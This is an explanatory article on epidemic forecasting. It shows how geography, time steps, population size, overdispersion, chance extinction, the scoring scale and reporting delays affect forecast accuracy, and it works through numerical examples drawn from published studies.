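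Hawaii has no bordering states, so the researchers treated California, Oregon and Washington as its neighbours. Spatial information consistently improved Hawaii's WIS, but it consistently made forecasts less accurate for Nebraska, which has six bordering states. Thivierge and colleagues suggest that states may be too large for spatial information to help much. For example, flu in Colorado might have little effect on Oklahoma because most Coloradans live far from most Oklahomans. Finer data might show a stronger effect, but this study could not test that. It also used final, revised figures, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

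One version used the same equation for every state and did worse than the last-value baseline, probably because states report very different levels of illness. According to Osthus and Moran, Montana's average is about 20% of the national average, while the District of Columbia's is about 250%. A single equation tends to pull the forecasts for both towards the same middle value. Training on many places at once can still work, as it did for Kim and colleagues, whose decision trees could treat places with high and low levels differently.

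The route flu takes also changes. US epidemics often begin in the Southeast, but *Understanding spatiotemporal clustering of seasonal influenza in the United States* notes that this pattern varies from year to year. If a model has learned from several seasons to use cases in Georgia as an early signal, its forecasts could be late in a year when flu starts elsewhere.

Grouping people by travel patterns may be more useful than grouping them by borders. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, researchers simulated the virus's spread in daily steps among 3,362 local populations in 220 countries. Their mechanistic model used a population grid with cells about 28 km wide at the equator to group people around airports, and moved them between places according to flight and commuting data. They fitted it to data up to June 18 and in September published forecasts of the coming autumn and winter peaks.

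Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues (2012), in *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading*, later checked these forecasts against surveillance data from 48 countries. The peak fell within the forecast's 95% range in 87% of the countries, and at most two weeks outside it in the rest. Accuracy dropped considerably when the model used only part of the flight data, as many earlier models had. This is good evidence that detailed travel data can help forecast when a new virus will peak in each country. It is much weaker evidence for the 3,362 local forecasts, because the researchers could check forecasts below the national level in only some countries.

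### The length of the time step

Long time steps hide growth when a disease goes through several rounds of infection between data points. If each case infects 1.5 others after five days, there are six rounds of infection in a 30-day month, and cases grow by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. In a week they grow by a factor of only 1.8. Dengue spreads more slowly because the virus must first develop inside a mosquito. If each round takes three weeks and each case still leads to 1.5 others, cases grow by a factor of 1.8 in a month, so monthly dengue data are about as coarse as weekly data for the faster disease.

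Monthly totals can also hide whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking. Suppose one town has 60, 100, 160 and 280 cases in four successive weeks, and another has 280, 160, 100 and 60. Both report 600 cases for the month. If the trends continue, the first town will have more than 450 cases the following week and the second fewer than 40. A model given only monthly totals will make the same forecast for both.

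Short time steps also preserve early signals. Meakin and colleagues cite studies in which COVID-19 cases predicted hospital admissions only four to seven days later. A model can use that delay if it has daily data, but weekly totals would hide much of it.

Many changes in daily counts have nothing to do with infection. Suppose 100 people a day fall ill, but clinics report 120 cases each weekday and 50 on each weekend day. A forecast made on Sunday that repeats the latest count will be 70 cases too low for Monday. A model can learn a consistent weekly pattern, but a public holiday will break it. Meakin and colleagues left weekday effects out of their admissions models because the pattern varied across Trusts.

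A seven-day average removes the weekly pattern but lags behind changes in cases. If cases grow by about 5% a day, the average of the last seven days is about 13% below today's level, so a forecast based on it starts too low unless it corrects for the lag. Weekly totals have a similar delay, and a forecaster may also have to wait several days for the current week to end.

Forecasts for smaller areas may need longer time steps. Yang and colleagues combined sparse zip-code counts into neighbourhoods of about 200,000 people. Even so, these counts were so noisy that several weeks could look like the peak, so the researchers judged their forecasts against three-week averages. A health department that asks for daily forecasts for every neighbourhood may get numbers that mostly reflect chance.

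### Inputs with different resolutions

A forecasting model may combine weather data on a grid, mobility data for a whole country and case counts by district. The modeller has to convert these to the same areas and time steps, and each conversion adds assumptions that cannot be checked within the model.

Suppose a district has a valley at 28°C and mountains at 14°C, each covering half the land. The average temperature across the land is 21°C, but if 90% of the people live in the valley, the average where people live is 26.6°C, which is much more relevant to dengue. A model that uses the land average may learn that dengue spreads well at 21°C, and then forecast outbreaks in a district where everyone lives at that temperature.

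National data cause the opposite problem. If a modeller copies each week's national mobility figure into the records of 50 districts, a year of data has 2,600 rows but only 52 mobility values. The model cannot learn from these values why districts differ, and it may treat a chance match between mobility and cases as strong evidence because the match appears 50 times. Filling in weekly values between monthly ones can also leak information from the future, since a value for the second week of June may depend on July's figure.

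Yang and colleagues had to make such a compromise in New York. Their neighbourhood data counted people with flu-like symptoms, who might have had other illnesses, so they multiplied the counts by the share of laboratory tests that were positive for flu. That share was available only for a much larger federal region, so part of the signal was the same in all 42 areas. If 30% of tests were positive in the region but only 10% of a neighbourhood's patients with symptoms had flu, the estimate for that neighbourhood would be three times too high.

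The English study had to estimate cases for each Trust because the government reported cases by council area and admissions by Trust. Meakin and colleagues divided each council area's cases among Trusts according to where its COVID-19 patients had gone before October 2020. If a Trust had received 60% of one council area's patients and 20% of another's, and the two areas now had 500 and 300 cases, they would assign it 300 + 60 = 360 cases. The percentages stayed fixed, so a new outbreak at the far end of the first area would still add 60% of its cases to this Trust's total, even if those patients went elsewhere.

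A study of the African region shows how far such combinations can extend. *Predictors of disease outbreaks at continentalscale in the African region* (2024) describes a model that combined environmental and cultural data with disease reports across nearly 18 million square kilometres. It predicted whether malaria, cholera, meningitis or yellow fever would be present in each district each week. The best result was an F1 score of 0.96, for malaria. This score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

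F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

Whether an F1 score of 0.96 is good depends on how common the disease is. If malaria were present in 92% of district-weeks, a model that always predicted malaria would have a sensitivity of 100%, a positive predictive value of 92% and an F1 score of 0.96. Also, in places where malaria never goes away, its presence is not an outbreak. The study makes a good case that weekly district-level prediction is feasible across much of a continent, but a health ministry cannot tell from the score whether cases are about to rise.

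### Making local and regional forecasts add up

Separate forecasts for towns and their district usually disagree. Suppose the forecasts are 60 admissions for town A, 50 for town B and 140 for the district. The towns' forecasts add up to only 110, so a district that orders supplies for 140 patients and towns that hire staff for 110 are preparing for different epidemics. Hierarchical forecasting makes the numbers consistent. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, describes several ways to do this, including:

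- Bottom-up forecasting adds the towns' forecasts and gives the district 110.
- Top-down forecasting keeps the district's 140 and divides it, for example into 70 for each town if they have had equal shares in the past.
- Optimal reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts.

The simplest reconciliation method changes every forecast by the same amount. The gap here is 30, so the method raises each town's forecast by 10 and lowers the district's by 10, giving 70, 60 and 130. A better method changes the less reliable forecasts more. If the variance of each town's forecast error is twice the district's, this method raises each town's forecast by 12 and lowers the district's by 6, giving 72, 62 and 134.

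The equal adjustment cannot increase the total squared error across the towns and the district, because the true numbers always add up and the method moves the forecasts to the nearest set of numbers that also does. But a single forecast can still get worse. If the two towns have 75 and 65 admissions, the total squared error falls from 450 to 150, but the district's forecast, which was exactly right at 140, is now wrong by 10.

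Gibson, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence*, tested reconciliation on FluSight forecasts for ten US regions and the country. They adjusted 83 entries from three seasons, each entry being one model's forecasts for one season. The best method gave more weight to populous regions and improved 79% of the entries. The average gain was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move three of the 33 models in 2018–19 up one place in the rankings. Regional forecasts improved, but national ones became slightly worse. Bottom-up forecasting improved 39% of entries, probably in part because it discards the national forecast.

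The 79% figure is somewhat flattering because it comes from the best of the four reconciliation methods the researchers compared. Under another scoring rule, the same method improved only 53% of entries, while a different method improved 90%. Reconciliation takes little extra work because it needs only the finished forecasts, but a forecasting team should test it on past seasons before assuming it will help.

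Small counts are harder to reconcile because the adjustment can make them negative. Suppose the forecasts are 60 cases for a town, 1 for a village and 40 for the two together. The equal adjustment subtracts 7 from each local forecast and adds 7 to the total, giving 53, −6 and 47. Comiskey also notes that standard methods may alter local forecasts whose intervals were already reliable. Her alternative adds up the full range of possible local outcomes, then shifts the regional result towards a separate regional forecast, without producing impossible counts.

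That method assumes that local outcomes are independent, a poor assumption during an epidemic. If ten towns each have a typical forecast error of 10 cases and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of their total is about 32. But if a new variant makes all ten forecasts too low by 10, the total is too low by 100, and a regional interval that assumed independence would be much too narrow. Shared errors may also help explain why Dante's state intervals had close to the intended coverage while its regional and national intervals contained too few outcomes.

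Bottom-up forecasting, which adds up forecasts for smaller areas, remains attractive where countries or districts already report separately. In *Hierarchical forecasting of COVID-19 cases in Africa using machine learning models*, Shoko, Sigauke and Makatjane (2026) forecast daily cases for 54 countries and added these up to get forecasts for five regions and the whole continent. A weighted average of two methods based on decision trees had lower errors than ARIMA and exponential smoothing. This comparison of models does not show whether adding up country forecasts gives a better continental forecast than modelling the continent directly.

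Forecasts at different levels can add up exactly and still all be wrong. For example, last-value forecasts always add up, because yesterday's local counts sum to yesterday's total. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) compared reconciliation with a neural network that learned to make hospital, regional and national forecasts roughly consistent. The reconciled forecasts added up exactly, while the network's differed between levels by 2.0% to 3.3%. But the network's lower-level forecasts summed to totals that were closer to the actual number of visits than those from the reconciled forecasts.

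## How population size changes what can be forecast

A model that forecasts well for a country of ten million people may fail in a town of ten thousand, even if the disease spreads the same way in both. Chance has a much larger effect on small numbers of cases, and in a small town the disease often dies out. Machine-learning models have the further problem that large places can dominate their training.

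### Counting noise

Suppose a disease causes an average of 10 cases per 100,000 people each week, and people catch it independently of one another. The weekly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical size of random variation) is the square root of the average.

| Population | Average weekly cases | Typical random variation | Weeks with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
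| 10 million | 1,000 | 3% | Practically none |
| 1 million | 100 | 10% | Practically none |
| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |

In the town of 10,000, the reported rate jumps between 0, 10, 20 and sometimes 30 per 100,000 while the real risk stays the same, so alarm thresholds may have to differ with population. No model can forecast these jumps. Even a forecaster who knew the risk exactly would be wrong, on average, by 74% of the mean count in the town, compared with 2.5% in the country. The town would need about 19 years to record as many cases as the country does in one week.

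Noise also makes growth harder to detect in a small population. If the risk rises by 50% from one week to the next, the country's count goes from about 1,000 to about 1,500, a clear increase. In the town, the expected count goes from 1 to 1.5, but the actual count rises only 49% of the time, stays the same 26% of the time and falls 25% of the time.

Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub generally improved on the last-value baseline by more in larger jurisdictions, such as states, than in counties. This is a little surprising, because the noise in small counts makes the baseline easier to beat. In the town with a steady risk, repeating last week's count gives an average error of 1.05 cases, while forecasting one case every week gives 0.74, which is 30% lower. A model that scores well against this baseline in small places may therefore only be smoothing out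 the noise.

### When counts vary more than Poisson allows

People do not catch infections independently. One case can infect a whole household, and a wet month can raise dengue across a region. Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows are overdispersed, and modellers usually describe them with a negative binomial distribution:

variance = average + average² / k

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a smaller k means more variation. With k = 10, the typical variation rises from 3% to 32% in the country of ten million, but only from 100% to 105% in the town. A large population averages out chance events that affect individuals separately, but not changes that affect everyone. The 3% in the table is therefore a minimum, and real national counts usually vary much more.

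In an extreme case, *Epidemiological Decoupling of COVID-19 in Pernambuco, Brazil (2020–2023)* fitted a Poisson model to the state's monthly COVID-19 cases and calculated a dispersion statistic of 15,871.5. The statistic should be close to 1 if the model is right. Most of the excess variation probably came from waves within each year rather than noise, because the model allowed only one average rate per year. *Comparative assessment of parameter estimation methods in the presence of overdispersion* (2019) notes more generally that extra variation may mean a model lacks important information, such as a change in people's behaviour.

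Whatever causes the extra variation, a model that assumes Poisson counts gives intervals that are too narrow. For an average of 100 cases, its 95% interval runs from about 81 to 120. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and k = 10, fewer than half of them will fall inside that interval. The variance is then 11 times what the model assumes, so its margin of error for the growth rate will also be only about a third as wide as it should be.

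*Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models* (2020) forecast a cumulative total of 96,876 COVID-19 deaths 17 days ahead. The actual total was 104,383, which was 7,507 higher. Even if Poisson noise applied to the whole total, a 95% interval would extend only about 610 deaths either side of the forecast. The overdispersed model's interval, 86,157 to 118,323, contained the actual total.

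The problem is most serious early in an outbreak, when there are few observations for estimating the variation. Cedar News' *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (2026) describes a comparison of Gaussian (bell-curve), Poisson and negative binomial models, each combined with an exponential curve for the early rise and a Gompertz curve for when cumulative infections begin to level off. According to the headline, coverage improved when the models allowed for overdispersion.

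Forecast intervals can contain far fewer outcomes than they should, and extra variation in the counts is only part of the reason. In separate simulations in *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026), models used the first 60 or 80 days of epidemics that peaked on day 95, with negative binomial counts (k = 10). Methods that relied on a single estimate of one uncertain parameter produced 90% intervals that contained only 50–60% of later daily counts. An ensemble raised this to 87–88%, but its intervals for the height of the peak, the figure a hospital planner would most want, contained the true value in only 68–70% of the simulations.

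### Chance extinction and superspreading

When only a few people are infectious, an outbreak can end by luck. Suppose each case infects 1.5 others on average, enough for an epidemic to grow. If the number that each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, 22% of cases infect nobody. An outbreak that starts with one imported case dies out if that person infects nobody, or if every chain of infection that the person starts dies out. The probability of extinction, q, therefore satisfies:

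q = e^(−1.5 × (1 − q))

The solution below 1 is q = 0.42, so the outbreak dies out about two times in five, even though the disease spreads well enough to cause an epidemic.

With many diseases, most infected people infect few others or none, while a few superspreaders infect many. For the virus that causes COVID-19, about 20% of infected people cause about 80% of further infections, according to Kucharski (2026), *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*. Using UK contact surveys and published estimates of viral load, Kucharski found that this was mainly because some people had far more contacts than others, rather than because they shed more virus.

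The negative binomial can describe this too, with k now measuring how unevenly cases infect others. The equation for extinction becomes:

q = (1 + 1.5 × (1 − q) / k)^(−k)

| Spread, with 1.5 infections per case on average | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that one imported case leads to no epidemic | Chance that five imported cases lead to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 42% | 1% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 40% | 67% | 13% |
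| Negative binomial, k = 0.3 | 58% | 83% | 40% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 76% | 93% | 70% |

*The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* quotes a classical rule that one case starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of people each case infects. The row for k = 1 matches this rule. With k = 0.3, about 19% of cases cause 80% of infections, which is close to the figure for COVID-19. With k = 0.1, 9% of cases cause about 81% of infections, so the 93% applies to a disease that spreads more unevenly than COVID-19.

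An average forecast is nearly useless in this situation. With k = 0.1, one imported case leads to an average of 7.6 new cases in the fifth round of infection. But 92% of the time that round has no new cases, and when the outbreak does last that long, the average is about 92 cases, so a forecast of eight describes neither outcome. A town's health department would benefit more from the probability of an outbreak and a separate estimate of its size.

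In a city with 1,000 infectious people, chance differences in how many people each one infects largely average out. The next round of infection will contain about 1,500 cases, with a typical variation of 2.6% under Poisson spread and 10% with superspreading (k = 0.1). Even with superspreading, the chance that all 1,000 chains will die out is negligible.

The population in which a disease spreads may also be much smaller than the number of residents. Mpox has spread in large cities mainly through sexual networks of men who have sex with men, where a few people have many more partners than the rest. Those few tend to be infected early, so growth slows sooner than it would if everyone had a similar number of partners. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Funk, 2026) compared five types of short-term forecast on simulated networks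 and on mpox cases from London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Models that included this early slowdown consistently performed best. A model based on London's total population would have greatly overestimated how much the outbreak could grow.

### Critical community size

A disease that is already established can die out by chance too. After a large measles epidemic, most children are immune, so cases become rare. In a small town, the last few cases may infect nobody, and measles is then absent until someone brings it back. The critical community size is the population above which a disease rarely dies out this way.

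The British statistician Maurice Bartlett estimated this size for measles in the 1950s. According to *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966), he calculated that a city needed about 2,500 cases a year to keep the disease going. Records from British and American cities suggested a higher figure, since measles faded out wherever there were fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 cases a year. Bartlett concluded that measles would fade out in any city with fewer than 250,000 to 300,000 people.

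After measles dies out in a city, visitors can bring it back so quickly that no gap appears in the records. Black therefore looked at 19 island communities, most of them fairly isolated, and found breaks in transmission in all those with fewer than 500,000 people. Guam, with 63,000 people, had measles in 80% of months, while Fiji, with 346,000, had it in 64%. Black attributed Guam's higher figure to its air links and large transient military population. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many infected travellers arrive in a place as well as its population.

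*Dynamics of Measles Epidemics* (Grenfell, Bjørnstad and Finkenstädt, 2002) directly tests how one model performs in 60 towns and cities in England and Wales before measles vaccination, from London, with 3.3 million people, to Teignmouth, with 10,500. Bartlett had divided such places into three types. Large cities always had measles, in regular cycles. Smaller cities had regular epidemics with short gaps between them, and small towns had irregular outbreaks separated by long gaps.

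The model of Grenfell and colleagues moves forward two weeks at a time. It calculates new infections from the numbers of susceptible and infected people, with more transmission during school terms, and adds newborns to the susceptible group. It reproduced the main pattern of London's epidemics up to the mid-1960s when started from the city's situation in early 1944 and run without randomness. Large epidemics mostly came every second year, but epidemics became annual after the post-war baby boom.

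The rules of transmission were similar in small towns, but the same calculation could not predict when epidemics would occur there. The timing depended on when the last chain of infection ended and when the next infected visitor arrived. Once Grenfell and colleagues added these random events, the model reproduced the irregular epidemics of small towns, though it still could not predict the date of a particular outbreak. Because of this randomness, a model that correctly describes how a disease spreads can still forecast poorly in a small population.

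The threshold varies widely between diseases. Black put it below 1,000 people for chickenpox, because the virus can stay dormant in the body. *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* estimates 150,000 to 250,000 for whooping cough in England and Wales before vaccination, and 800,000 to 1 million afterwards. For the MERS coronavirus in camels, *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* gives about 10,000 to 70,000 animals.

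The threshold for one disease can also change with the birth rate. In simulations from *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007), the critical size for measles doubled as the birth rate rose from 15 to 30 per 1,000 people a year. More births mean more susceptible children, but the larger epidemics left fewer cases in the quiet periods between them. At 40 births per 1,000, epidemics came every year, the quiet periods were less extreme and the critical size was much lower. A threshold from 1950s England could therefore be wrong for a country with a different birth rate, or for England now.

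Most of these gaps don't appear in national data. *Think globally, act locally* examined monthly measles reports from 144 countries between 2002 and 2010, and only 11 countries reported a month with no cases. Many of the others probably had towns without measles for months at a time. A model trained on those countries' national data would have no examples of the disease disappearing and returning, which is what a small town's health department most needs to forecast.

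Below the critical size, a forecast depends largely on imported cases. Suppose an infected visitor reaches a town once every 20 weeks on average, and each visit has a 17% chance of starting an epidemic, as in the table's row for k = 0.3. The chance of an epidemic starting in the next four weeks is about 3%, and in the next year about 35%. A confident yes or no would hide this uncertainty, even if an official might find it more helpful than 3%. The town's own case counts are mostly zeros and contain almost no information about when the next infected visitor will come.

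### How large places dominate training

Developers often train one machine-learning model on data from all places together, so that data from each place can inform forecasts for the others. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error. If that error is measured in number of cases, places with large populations influence the model much more than places with small ones.

Suppose a model forecasts 4,400 cases in a city that has 4,000, and 60 in a town that has 40. The city's forecast is 10% too high, an error of 400 cases, and the town's is 50% too high, an error of 20. Many models minimise squared error, which is 160,000 for the city and 400 for the town. A small improvement in the city's forecast therefore reduces the total by more than a perfect forecast for the town would, so training will favour the city whenever the two conflict.

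Raw counts can also make a model look skilful when it has only learned which places are large. Suppose three places average 40, 400 and 4,000 cases a week, and each place's weekly count typically differs from its average by 30%. A model that forecasts each place's average every week never predicts a rise or a fall. Its R², the share of variation in the counts that the forecasts explain, is 0.87 across the three places together but zero within any one of them.

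#### A neural network from March 2020

An early COVID-19 model had this problem. *Modeling the Spread of COVID-19 Infection Using a Multilayer Perceptron* (Car, Baressi Šegota and colleagues, 2020) used counts from 406 locations over 51 days, ending on March 12, 2020. The neural network's only inputs were latitude, longitude and the number of days since January 22. It did not use a place's population or its earlier counts.

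Car and colleagues tried 5,376 combinations of settings. The best network for confirmed cases had an R² of 0.986, which fell to 0.94 in cross-validation. Most cases were then in China, so a network could explain much of the variation by learning the coordinates of the worst-affected Chinese provinces. They also split the data at random, which leaks information from neighbouring days. Their results show how well the network filled in missing values, but provide very little evidence of what it would have forecast for March 13.

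Car and colleagues recognised part of the problem. They wrote that the model was largely fitted to the Chinese data and suggested testing other measures, such as the percentage of the population infected. They also noted that the model followed sudden jumps poorly. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but high R² values from pooled raw counts still deserve the same suspicion.

#### Why decision trees stop at past records

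An ordinary decision tree sorts each new example into a group of similar training examples and forecasts the group's average outcome. An average cannot exceed the largest value in the group, so the tree cannot forecast more cases than the highest count in its training data. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees and has the same limit.

Suppose the highest weekly count in the training data was 400. Cases now stand at 380 and are growing by 20% a week, so the next three counts will be 456, 547 and 657, but a random forest's forecasts will never go above 400. Boosted trees can sometimes go a little higher because they add up a series of corrections, but their forecasts also level off once the inputs go beyond the range of the training data.

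This limit is easy to avoid if the developer notices it. A tree can forecast the ratio of next week's count to this week's instead of the count itself. If its training data include growth of 20%, it can forecast 380 × 1.2 = 456. Training on rates from many places also helps, since a rate that would be a record in one town may have occurred elsewhere.

#### The exception for typhoid

Tree models can still do well when cases stay within their usual range. In *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time* (2022), Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory forecast monthly cases of typhoid, Q fever and campylobacteriosis, a common form of food poisoning. They trained their models on regional data from seven countries for 2009 to 2017 and tested them on Australia, Israel and the United States from January to August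 2018.

Boosted trees had the lowest error overall for all three diseases, but other methods did slightly better on some of the typhoid data. For example, a statistical model had the lowest squared error in Australia, and a simple neural network that was otherwise the worst model did best when forecasting six to eight months ahead. In the test year, no region had more than 19 typhoid cases in a month, whereas Queensland had up to 7,742 cases of campylobacteriosis.

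Typhoid errors were between 0.2 and 0.8 on the study's various measures, and Dixon and colleagues considered the differences too small to matter in practice. With so few cases, the ranking of the models could easily be due to chance. The results show that a complex model had little room to improve typhoid forecasts, but they don't establish that statistical models are better for rare diseases.

Dixon and colleagues also report that every model did better in the 20 regions with the fewest cases than in the 20 with the most. This is consistent with the argument about counting noise, because they measured error as a number of cases. Forecasting zero when one case occurs is an error of 1, and forecasting 950 when 1,000 occur is an error of 50, though the second forecast is much better. Many of the low-count regions also had no cases at all, and nearly any model can learn to keep forecasting zero.

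### Counts, rates and logarithms

Developers can reduce the dominance of large places by changing the scale on which they measure error. The choice can reverse the verdict on which forecast was worse. Here are the errors for the city and the town again, assuming that the city has 4 million people and the town 40,000:

| Scale | City: forecast 4,400, actual 4,000 | Town: forecast 60, actual 40 |
|---|---|---|
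| Cases | 400 | 20 |
| Square root of cases | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 10 | 50 |
| Natural logarithm of cases | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The city's error is larger on the first two scales, and the town's is larger on the other two. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that the square root gives places similar weight if all the variation is Poisson noise. In that case the city's error is more surprising, because it is more than six times the typical random variation, while the town's is about three times. If variation instead grows in proportion to the number of cases, as it does when forecasters are equally uncertain about growth everywhere, the logarithm gives places similar weight.

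Bosse and colleagues estimated how the weighted interval score (WIS) rises with the forecast number of cases or deaths, using seven models' forecasts for 32 locations in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub from March 2021 to December 2022. An exponent of 0.5 in this relationship would favour scoring forecasts on a square-root scale, and an exponent of 1 would favour a log scale. The estimates were between 0.83 and 0.89, much closer to 1. On the square-root scale, the expected score for 100,000 cases was more than ten times that for 10 cases, while on the log scale the two differed by a factor of about two.

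In an epidemic, the error on the log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. In the earlier example, where a model assumed growth of 0.05 a day and the true rate was 0.08, the log error after 14 days is 0.42, whether the place started with 40 cases or 4,000. Overestimating the growth rate produces a larger error in cases than underestimating it by the same amount, while the log errors are equal in size. From 100 cases and a true growth rate of 0.05, a model that assumes 0.08 is 533 cases too high after 28 days, and one that assumes 0.02 is 231 too low.

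When Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many forecasts, the hub's models ranked differently on the two scales. The log scale penalised models more for missing the start of a rise, when counts were still low, and less for missing the fall after a peak. One model that often forecast too many cases moved up the rankings. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

Logarithms work badly for very small counts. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome. In the town with an average of one case a week, forecasting one case when none occurs then gives an error of 0.69, the same as forecasting about 8,000 cases in a city that has 4,000. The town's error is due to chance, but the city's could leave it with twice the staff it needs. Adding 10 instead of 1 reduces the town's error to 0.10 and barely changes the city's. Adding 0.001 to the hub's data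 gave the smallest places the most weight.

The developer also has to transform the forecasts and observations before calculating the weighted interval score (WIS). Taking the logarithm of the WIS afterwards gives a score that is no longer proper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best on it.

Rates per 100,000 avoid the problem with zeros and suit a model that learns from places of different sizes, but they don't show how much data each rate is based on. Three cases in a town of 10,000 and 3,000 cases in a country of ten million are both 30 per 100,000. If the usual weekly rate is 10 per 100,000, the town will reach 30 or more by chance in 8% of weeks, and the country practically never will. A model that gives every rate equal weight will therefore learn a lot of noise from small towns.

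The best scale depends on the forecast's purpose. An agency that distributes a national stock of antiviral drugs should care most about errors in the number of cases, because a 10% error in a large city involves more patients than a 50% error in a town. A programme meant to serve every district equally has reason to prefer logarithms or rates. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as the original one, which would also reveal a model that does well only in large places.

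### Models built for small counts

A model can also account for population directly. It can forecast counts with a Poisson or negative binomial distribution and include population as a fixed term, which statisticians call an offset:

log(average cases) = log(population) + effects of season, recent cases and other inputs

With a population offset, the model's effects describe the case rate, so the model does not have to learn that large places have more cases. Its distribution also allows for more relative noise where the average is low, so three cases in a small town have much less influence than 3,000 in a country. The Pernambuco study used a population offset to compare COVID-19 rates between years.

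*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a full negative binomial distribution for each place instead of a single number. In a simulation with complicated, nonlinear patterns, its average score was 1.386 (lower is better), compared with 1.435 for a standard negative binomial regression and 2.166 for repeating the last count. The network beat the regression in all ten repetitions, but by only 3.4% on average. The regression alone achieved most of the improvement over repeating the last count, so the choice of distribution may matter more than the neural network when counts are low.

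Very small outbreaks may justify an even simpler model. *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) forecast weekly cases in Florida's 2022–2023 dengue outbreak with a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the few available counts. Over one eight-week period, the model's median forecasts had an RMSE of 1.58 cases, compared with 4.36 for a Poisson model. But it assigned better probabilities than the Poisson model in only six weeks of a separate 14-week period, and it tended to do worse when cases changed sharply.

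## How errors and delays in case data mislead a model

Case counts can be wrong even in a country large enough for random variation to average out. A health agency counts only the infections reported to it, and that number depends on who gets tested, how fast laboratories report and which cases the rules include. If a model uses the counts without adjusting for these factors, a change in any of them can alter its forecast as though the number of infections had changed.

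### From infection to database entry

Suppose 1,000 people in a city catch flu in one week. Of these, 700 fall ill, 280 see a doctor, and the doctors test 140. The test detects the virus in 112 of them, and 12 of those results never reach the health department, which records 100 cases. Rodríguez and colleagues draw these stages as a pyramid that narrows from infection to death. Clinical records include only people who sought care, but internet searches can also reflect people who are ill at home, and wastewater can contain virus from people with no symptoms.

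Infections take time to appear in case data because people incubate the virus, wait before seeing a doctor, and then wait for a result. According to *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), confirmed cases, hospital admissions and deaths lag behind infections by days to weeks, and these delays make forecasts worse near turning points.

Case reports can change after they arrive. Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025) describes US agencies that receive many reports by fax or phone and must remove duplicates, correct errors and fill in missing details. If a patient tests positive at a clinic and again in hospital, the agency may count two cases until someone matches the records. A suspected case may turn out to be a different illness. Late reports raise the count, while removing duplicates and reclassifying cases lowers it.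 Zhao (2026), in *Reflections on predictive modeling for infectious diseases*, notes that underreporting and misreporting are a particular concern early in an outbreak, when diagnoses are often unclear.

Steady underreporting does little harm to a short forecast. If a city always records a tenth of infections, a 20% rise in infections appears as a 20% rise in cases. Underreporting matters more in a mechanistic model, which depends on an estimate of how many people are still susceptible. In a town of 10,000 with the same reporting rate and 300 recorded cases, 3,000 infections have left 70% of people susceptible, but a model that used the recorded cases would put the figure at 97%. With a transmission rate of 0.14 and a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, it would forecast growth of 3.6% a day, although the epidemic has just begun to shrink.

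### When growth looks like decline

Delays are more harmful because they affect the newest counts most. Suppose the true case counts for three successive weeks are 100, 120 and 144, but only 60% of the third week's cases have been reported. The database shows 100, 120 and 86. Cases are growing by 20% a week but seem to have fallen by 28% in the third week.

If growth continues, the following week will have 173 cases. A model that extends the apparent decline forecasts 62. The last-value baseline forecasts 86, which is about half the true number but closer than the model's.

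Agencies can avoid this by leaving out the newest data, but their forecasts then start further in the past. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes 15 reports that researchers sent to New Zealand's health authorities between June and October 2025. The August 1 report used COVID-19 data up to July 27 and influenza data up to July 19. Each forecast covered the 28 days after its data ended, so the influenza forecast extended only 15 days past the report date.

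### Estimating the missing reports

A nowcast, like the one in the German forecasting project, keeps the newest data and estimates what is missing. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains that a nowcast differs from a forecast because the events have already happened and only the reports are late. The simplest method scales up the newest count by how much past counts grew after their first publication. If an agency has usually received 60% of a week's reports by the end of that week, the nowcast divides 86 by 0.6 and gets 143, almost exactly the true number.

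The share of case reports that arrive on time varies, so a nowcast needs its own interval. If the share has ranged from 50% to 70%, the true count could be anywhere from 123 to 172, and growth since the previous week anywhere from 2% to 43%. A forecast that starts from 143 as if it were exact will have intervals that are too narrow. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how fast an epidemic is spreading, recommends pairing such estimates with a nowcast in practice, and says the effect of the nowcast's uncertainty needs further study.

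Nowcasts fail when reporting delays change. Over Christmas, closed offices might cut the share of cases reported on time from 60% to 40%. The database would then show 58 of the 144 cases, and the nowcast would be 97, an apparent fall of 19% in a week when cases rose by 20%. Faster reporting also causes errors. If a new electronic system raised the share to 80%, the database would show 115 cases and the nowcast would be 192.

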